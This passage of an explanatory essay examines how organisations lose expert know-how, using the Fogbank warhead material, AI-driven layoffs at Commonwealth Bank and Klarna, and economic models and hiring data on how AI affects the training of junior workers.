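The number of people who leave at once also matters, because colleagues usually fill the gap when someone leaves. Suppose three operators know how to deal with a rare fault and each has a 12% chance of leaving in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three leave in the same year is about 1 in 580. If all three are 58 and the company offers early retirement to everyone over 55, they could easily leave together. Jäger and colleagues also found that each additional replacement costs more than the one before.

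The Illinois case shows that an organisation can lose many people without disaster if plenty of others know the work. The danger is greatest when a small group leaves together, nobody else does the same job, and the organisation does not need their knowledge again for years. All three conditions were present in the production of a material for American nuclear warheads.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead for Trident submarine missiles. Its composition and purpose are secret. According to *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), the United States made W76 warheads between 1978 and 1987. It later closed the plant that made Fogbank, and the documents describing how to make the material were lost or incomplete.

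In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, decided to make Fogbank again so that it could refurbish the W76 warhead. By then it had lost almost all its knowledge of the process, according to a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, also reported in 2009 that NNSA had lost this knowledge because it had kept few records in the 1980s and nearly all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

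The agency built a new facility and worked from the surviving records, but the new material did not behave like the old. Investigators eventually traced the difference to an impurity in the original Fogbank. According to Historic Mysteries, the impurity came from a substance in the ingredients that modern cleaning methods were removing. This removal was part of the reason the new process failed.

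The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered. According to the Los Alamos article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, they had specified only a maximum for the substance that produced it, so anyone reading the specification would have assumed that less was better. The process had worked because the old cleaning methods happened to leave enough of the substance behind.

Even if NNSA had asked, the original staff could not have said which impurity was essential. This was not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because no worker had a feel for it. But the staff could have told an interviewer where the ingredients came from and how they cleaned them, and NNSA could have kept samples of each ingredient. With these records and samples, later scientists might have found the difference much sooner. Records of a process that works for reasons nobody fully understands should include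 ordinary details that seem irrelevant.

GAO reported that NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO also criticised NNSA for not carrying out its own plan to reduce the risk, so lost know-how only partly explains the cost. The new process was better than the original because the scientists now knew which impurity they needed and could control it.

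The agency had a source of the material besides new production. A contractor's president described a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that reprocessed a secret material from old weapons for use in refurbished ones. Arms Control Wonk (2008) concluded that this was Fogbank. Reusing material from old products can give an organisation time to relearn how to make it, but only until the supply runs out.

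The loss of Fogbank also had political uses. At the time, NNSA wanted to develop the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that would have avoided an expensive special material. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complains that supporters of new warheads used the loss to argue for them, when the agency only had to give some priority to making Fogbank again. This complaint plays down a year's delay and a $69 million bill. But the group is right that the loss was reversible, at least for an organisation with a national laboratory and a large budget.

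### Commonwealth Bank and the demand for staff

Fogbank's makers left in the normal course of events, and a better record could have preserved only their knowledge. Employers who replace staff with AI are removing people who could have stayed. Some have reversed their decisions. There are simpler explanations for this than the one common in news reports, which often treat the reversals as proof that the workers' know-how was irreplaceable.

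In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it was cutting 45 customer service jobs, including Kathryn Sullivan's, after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

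In August the bank apologised and withdrew the redundancies. It said it had not properly considered everything relevant to the decision and that the jobs were still needed. The affected staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave.

The reversal came about a month after the announcement, so there had been little time for know-how to disappear. The bank described misjudging how many people it needed, which is easy to do. For example, a call centre that gets 10,000 calls a week needs 50 agents if each can handle 200. Its managers expect a bot to answer 20% of calls, so they dismiss ten agents. Then calls rise by 10% and the bot answers only 10% of them. That leaves 9,900 calls for the agents, and the centre needs 50 of them again. It would need that many even if a beginner could learn the job in a day.

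### Klarna's partial retreat

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a harder case to interpret. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so customers could always speak to a human.

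Lower quality is closer to what we would expect if Klarna had lost know-how. An experienced agent may notice that a customer who asks about a late fee is worried about fraud. But customers may also prefer talking to a person, and Klarna has not published figures that would separate this preference from the effect of lost know-how. Klarna also kept the AI assistant, which continued to do most of the work, and changed its mind only about the rest.

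Surveys that ask employers whether they regret redundancies have the same weakness. In 2025 Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, reported that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made people redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% said they had made the wrong decisions about the redundancies. They could have meant that they dismissed too many people, chose the wrong ones or bought a disappointing product.

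### Telling lost know-how from a shortage of staff

An employer can tell a staff shortage from a loss of know-how by looking at what goes wrong and what fixes it. In a shortage, queues get longer for every kind of request, and newly trained staff shorten them. When know-how has been lost, customers may get an answer quickly but come back with the same problem, particularly if it is unusual. New staff will then help less than former staff, at least at first.

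A third possibility is that the AI system never had the know-how. The company may have trained it on routine conversations while experienced agents handled the difficult cases by phone. If those agents still work there, the company can send such cases back to them and use their answers to improve the system. Once they have left, the company has to find them or pay for the know-how to be learned again.

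The longer an employer waits, the harder it is to reverse a decision to let experienced staff go. Commonwealth Bank could offer people their old jobs after a month, but after two years many would have found other work, the rest would be out of practice, and the bank's products and rules would have changed. An employer that is unsure about an AI system could keep some experienced staff until the system has handled a full year of work, including the busiest weeks and the annual tax deadline, although this would still not test it on a fault that occurs once in ten years.

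## How new experts are formed once the old ones are replaced

Experienced staff an employer keeps as a safeguard will also retire, so someone has to learn their jobs before then. In most skilled trades and professions, people learn by doing simpler work beside someone who knows the job. An employer that gives that simpler work to an AI system may have no experts left to interview in twenty years.

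### How juniors pay for their training

Training is expensive because a trainee takes up an expert's time and may later leave for a competitor. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms would therefore not pay to teach skills that other firms could use. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers get round this by having juniors do useful work while they learn, so the firm recovers its costs before they can leave. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts.

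Suppose Ruth's chemical plant pays a trainee $50,000 a year. He takes readings, cleans strainers and writes up the shift log. This work is worth $45,000 to the plant, but training him takes $15,000 of Ruth's time. The plant therefore loses $20,000 on him in his first year, which it can recover later if he produces more than he is paid. If an AI system takes over the readings and the log, his remaining work might be worth only $15,000, and the first-year loss rises to $50,000. The plant may then prefer to hire an experienced operator from a competitor, which works only as long as competitors keep training people.

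A record of Ruth's knowledge can also make training less attractive to the trainee. People accept low pay and dull work partly because they learn things they could not learn elsewhere. If an AI stand-in answers questions as Ruth would, the trainee has less reason to accept those terms. He could also rely on it every shift and never learn to diagnose a fault alone.

### Surgical residents without practice

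Trainees can lose chances to practise even when they keep their jobs. In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2018) compared how residents (doctors training in a speciality) learned traditional and robotic surgery. He observed five hospitals over two years and studied learning at another 13 through interviews. In traditional open surgery, residents learned well by helping with operations and gradually doing more of the work themselves.

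Robotic surgery greatly reduced surgical residents' role in operations. The surgeon controls the instruments from a console and needs less help, so a resident may mostly watch. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice". American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012, so the problem probably affected many residents.

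A few residents became competent anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed away from patients, and worked through difficulties with little supervision. Hospitals tolerated this because it produced capable surgeons. But early specialisation leaves less time for other surgery, and a resident who struggles without supervision may put patients at risk.

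Beane studied robots that carry out a surgeon's movements, not AI that makes decisions. His figure measures the residents' practice and does not show how much worse they became at operating. His study is still relevant to employers who use AI, because an expert who no longer needs help may stop giving trainees anything to do, and employers will not detect this by counting trainees.

### Garicano and Rayo on when training still pays

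Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to their earlier model, in which an expert teaches slowly in exchange for a novice's work. The first instalment of knowledge is free and lets the novice produce 1/e of full output. Once AI can do simple work almost for free, a novice has nothing to offer until he can outperform it. The result depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

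ratio = output of a fully trained graduate / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), AI replaces only knowledge that the expert was already giving away, so training is at least as profitable as before AI. If the ratio is lower, AI also replaces some of the knowledge the expert used to sell, so training becomes shorter and may stop being worthwhile.

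For example, a fully trained lawyer might produce work worth $300,000 a year, and a novice who can just outperform AI might produce $100,000. Training is safe at this ratio of 3. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $150,000 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2 and training is no longer guaranteed. But if better AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to $450,000, the ratio returns to 3. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), Luis Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

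The result depends on the assumption that novices cannot pay for training in advance or commit to paying later. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts in which people accept lower pay for an extended period after training, as well as government grants and loans. Universities could also teach students enough to outperform AI from their first day at work, though this becomes harder as AI improves.

Garicano and Rayo's ratio would be hard to measure, and nobody seems to have published it for a range of occupations. Training may also continue when the ratio is below e. An expert who teaches only for profit would stop, but an employer that will need a successor to Ruth may train one at a loss.

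### Ide on who learns from the best experts

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), the harm comes from a change in who teaches whom. In the 2026 revision of the model, experts need help with routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks and novices do the rest, and each novice acquires the skill of the expert he works for. The best experts each train more than one novice, so their skill spreads and the least skilled experts drop out. Over the long run, output is multiplied in each generation by

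(N − I)^θ

Here N is the amount of routine work each expert needs, measured in novices, and I is the part that machines do, so each expert trains N − I novices. The parameter θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

In Ide's illustration, each working expert trains 1.7 novices and the parameter θ is 0.5, so output grows by about 30% per generation. Better machines reduce the number of novices per expert to 1.2 and growth to about 10%. Output jumps by 68% at first because the machines are more productive than novices and more experts can work, but after three generations it is no higher than it would have been without the better machines.

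In this example, the best experts take on fewer novices, though no novice loses a job. The rest learn from less skilled experts and later become less skilled teachers themselves. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues as evidence that the choice of mentor matters. They found that young engineers at a large American company received more feedback and later wrote better code when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues.

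The slowdown depends on the assumption that each expert can run only one project. If machines save the best experts enough time to run several, they may train more novices in total, and growth speeds up. Technology that creates new tasks for juniors has the same effect, and automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points more to lost junior work than to experts running more projects.

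Experts may automate more than is good for society under a separate assumption that novices have no savings and wages cannot fall below zero. A novice then cannot pay a top expert what the training will be worth over a career, so the expert ignores part of that value when choosing between a novice and a machine.

The September 2025 version of the paper estimated that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 percentage points from a baseline of 2%, and that automating 30% would lower it by 0.35 points. In the 30% case, a one-time productivity gain of 7% would disappear within 20 years, and output would be about 14% lower by 2100 than without AI.

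Ide called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and left it out of the main text of the 2026 revision. The calculation assumes that AI does not speed up innovation and that 65% of growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. If passing on tacit knowledge accounted for 30% of growth instead, the same formula would give a loss of only 0.07 points in the 30% case.

### Knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a whole community could lose knowledge. People in the model need general knowledge, which they can share, and knowledge of their own situation. For example, an operator at a chemical plant needs to know how any pump behaves when it is short of water, and what is happening to the one in front of them. Working out a fault teaches the operator both, and some of the general knowledge reaches other people.

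An AI agent that gives accurate advice about the particular pump saves the operator this effort. Each operator makes better decisions at first, but fewer of them add to what everyone knows. As general knowledge shrinks, learning becomes less rewarding, so people put in even less effort. General knowledge can eventually fall to zero if the AI is accurate enough and operators cut their effort sharply enough in response to its advice. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate AI leaves people worse off in the long run.

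Acemoglu and colleagues show that limiting the accuracy of AI advice could prevent the collapse. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Pooling human knowledge better also helps, and doesn't require worse advice. South Korea's planned library of craftsmen's know-how could do some of this pooling, if people keep learning things worth adding.

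*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model because nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI advice. It reports that public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 25%. This fall does not show that people know less.

The paper also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. Some general knowledge then survives, but the main results still hold unless AI-generated data can fully replace human effort. Full replacement may be possible where a computer can check new results, but it is harder at a plant that has to run a pump to test an idea about it.

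In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results on stability. Older people can pass on what they know even when the young make little effort to discover it themselves, but this is of little help to an employer that has already replaced its older staff.

### Junior hiring in the United States

The best American evidence on junior jobs comes from payroll records that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) rank occupations by their exposure to language models, meaning how many of their tasks a model could do or help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment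 in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found faster employment growth for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the concern that employers still want experts but are training fewer of them.

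Critics have suggested several other causes. The table compares young people's employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after allowing for some of them. It uses firms with records going back to 2018.

| Allowing for | Difference in growth, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
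| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The same economists had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates poorly explained the fall in entry-level hiring. Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic does not fully explain the gap either, since it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out those companies and all computer occupations. The gap also appears with other measures of exposure to AI.

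A more serious objection is that controlling for education halves the estimate, and what remains could be due to chance. Employers may want fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI is replacing the knowledge that graduates learn from books, and the data cannot distinguish between the two. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore do not claim that AI caused the decline.

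Comparisons between employers show a similar pattern. Ide reports that Hosseini and Lichtinger found 9% less junior employment at firms that had adopted generative AI than at firms that had not, with no change for senior staff. But firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways that affect hiring. Ide also cites Johnston and Makridis, who found gains in employment and pay for younger workers, and a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found little effect on earnings.

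*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) discusses a pattern in which schooling and the later years of experience add less to pay than before, while the early years of experience add more. If this pattern is widespread, practice is becoming more valuable at the age when fewer people can get it. The smaller pay gain from later experience may mean that some older skills are becoming obsolete.

### The Bank of Korea's reports

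South Korea's central bank found a similar difference between age groups, but attributes it only partly to AI. According to *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소* (Hong, 2026), the bank reported in August that the country had lost 285,000 youth jobs in four years, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs, including 173,000 in exposed industries. The 94% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of young people worked in those industries at the start.

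Oh Sam-il, who leads the bank's employment research team, said it was hard to call AI the main cause and more reasonable to say that it was speeding up or amplifying existing changes in hiring and work. The bank also pointed to over-hiring during the pandemic and employers' preference for experienced staff. Remote work contributed too, because juniors had fewer chances to get feedback and know-how from senior colleagues. This suggests that an employer can weaken training without automating anything.

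In its October report, the bank put more emphasis on the structure of the economy. *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026) reports that semiconductor manufacturing drives growth but creates relatively few regular jobs. The bank also blamed strong protection for existing employees, which can make employers reluctant to hire. Hong says the number of young people entering regular jobs has fallen by about 15% to 20%. Employers already preferred experienced staff before the pandemic, and the bank thinks AI has strengthened this preference by taking over basic research and analysis.

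The bank wants more flexible employment rules, which could open jobs to young people but would also make it easier for employers to dismiss older workers after recording their know-how. The Korean and American figures do not measure expertise or show which employers have extracted it. If it takes 15 years to become an expert, a fall in hiring that began in 2023 will not cause a shortage of experts until the late 2030s.

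### Learning faster with AI

AI may also shorten the time it takes to become an expert. It helped new customer support agents catch up with more experienced colleagues. If it could do the same in other jobs, an employer could train fewer people for less time and still have enough experts.

How much people learn depends on what the AI leaves for them to do. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment with an AI tutor that withheld solutions and made students show their own working. Their performance more than doubled while they had the tutor, and they did no worse without it. An employer could similarly restrict a stand-in so that it asks a trainee for a diagnosis before giving its own.

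Records of past decisions are useful for this kind of teaching. *The Capability Transfer* compares them to the material historians learn from when they reconstruct a decision as it stood before anyone knew the outcome and compare it with others. Ruth's interview could become an exercise in which the trainee sees the trembling flow reading at 02:10, hears about the storm and has to choose what to do. An AI system could then change the details, for example by making the fault a bad sensor, so that in a week the trainee might practise more rare faults than Ruth saw in thirty years.

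Exercises cannot replace all real work, because they contain only what their designers thought to include. *The Capability Transfer* therefore recommends "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors work unaided on some of the tasks that AI cannot yet do. The employer gets lower-quality work in the short run. The paper may overestimate this loss for tasks just beyond AI's abilities, because its model does not distinguish using AI to learn from using it to finish the work.

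The Bank of Korea also recommends that job training combine real work with guidance from skilled people, instead of teaching general AI use. It wants subsidies to reward training and experience, not just the number of people hired. Such programmes would be easier to start while skilled people are still there to provide the guidance.

### New machines and unfamiliar faults

When workers meet a situation that the contributors to a record of past work never faced, they have to investigate it themselves. Suppose the plant replaces Ruth's pumps with sealed, magnet-driven ones. Her advice to check the strainer may still be right, but the new pump may sound different when it runs short of water and may tolerate a different range of flow. The old advice will stay in the record until somebody notices the difference and corrects it.

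A current AI agent can go beyond the record by reading the new pump's manual, working out from general physics why vapour bubbles would form, comparing sensor readings and suggesting a test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite 2025 research in which AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so an agent may well diagnose a fault that nobody at the plant has seen.

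Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI is much less helpful with unusual cases, where the user's own expertise matters more. Better models will weaken this argument, but they cannot make up for a missing measurement. If a new pump has no vibration sensor, an AI agent needs someone to listen to the pump. The agent also needs permission to try a remedy and a way to tell whether it worked, and a wrong guess about a reactor's cooling could be dangerous.

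Some jobs may therefore not need another generation of human experts. These are most likely to be jobs where an agent can practise safely, mistakes do little damage and a test quickly shows whether the result is right. The robots that Luo and colleagues trained to assemble circuit boards improved through this kind of practice. If an agent can also learn to handle new products this way, training people to do the work by hand would mainly preserve a craft.

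An employer still needs people who can judge what the AI produces when only an expert can tell good work from bad. Ide argues that this would hold even if AI made much of today's tacit knowledge obsolete. Automated tests or a second AI system could do some of the checking, but two systems trained on the same records may make the same mistakes.

An employer that is unsure whether it will need human experts can treat training as insurance. Suppose it costs $60,000 a year to keep one person practising a skill that an AI system normally handles, and $3 million to rebuild the skill after everyone has lost it. If the trained person would prevent that whole cost, the training pays when the chance of needing the skill in a given year is above 2%. Below 2%, the employer would do better to save the money, unless losing the skill could also injure someone.
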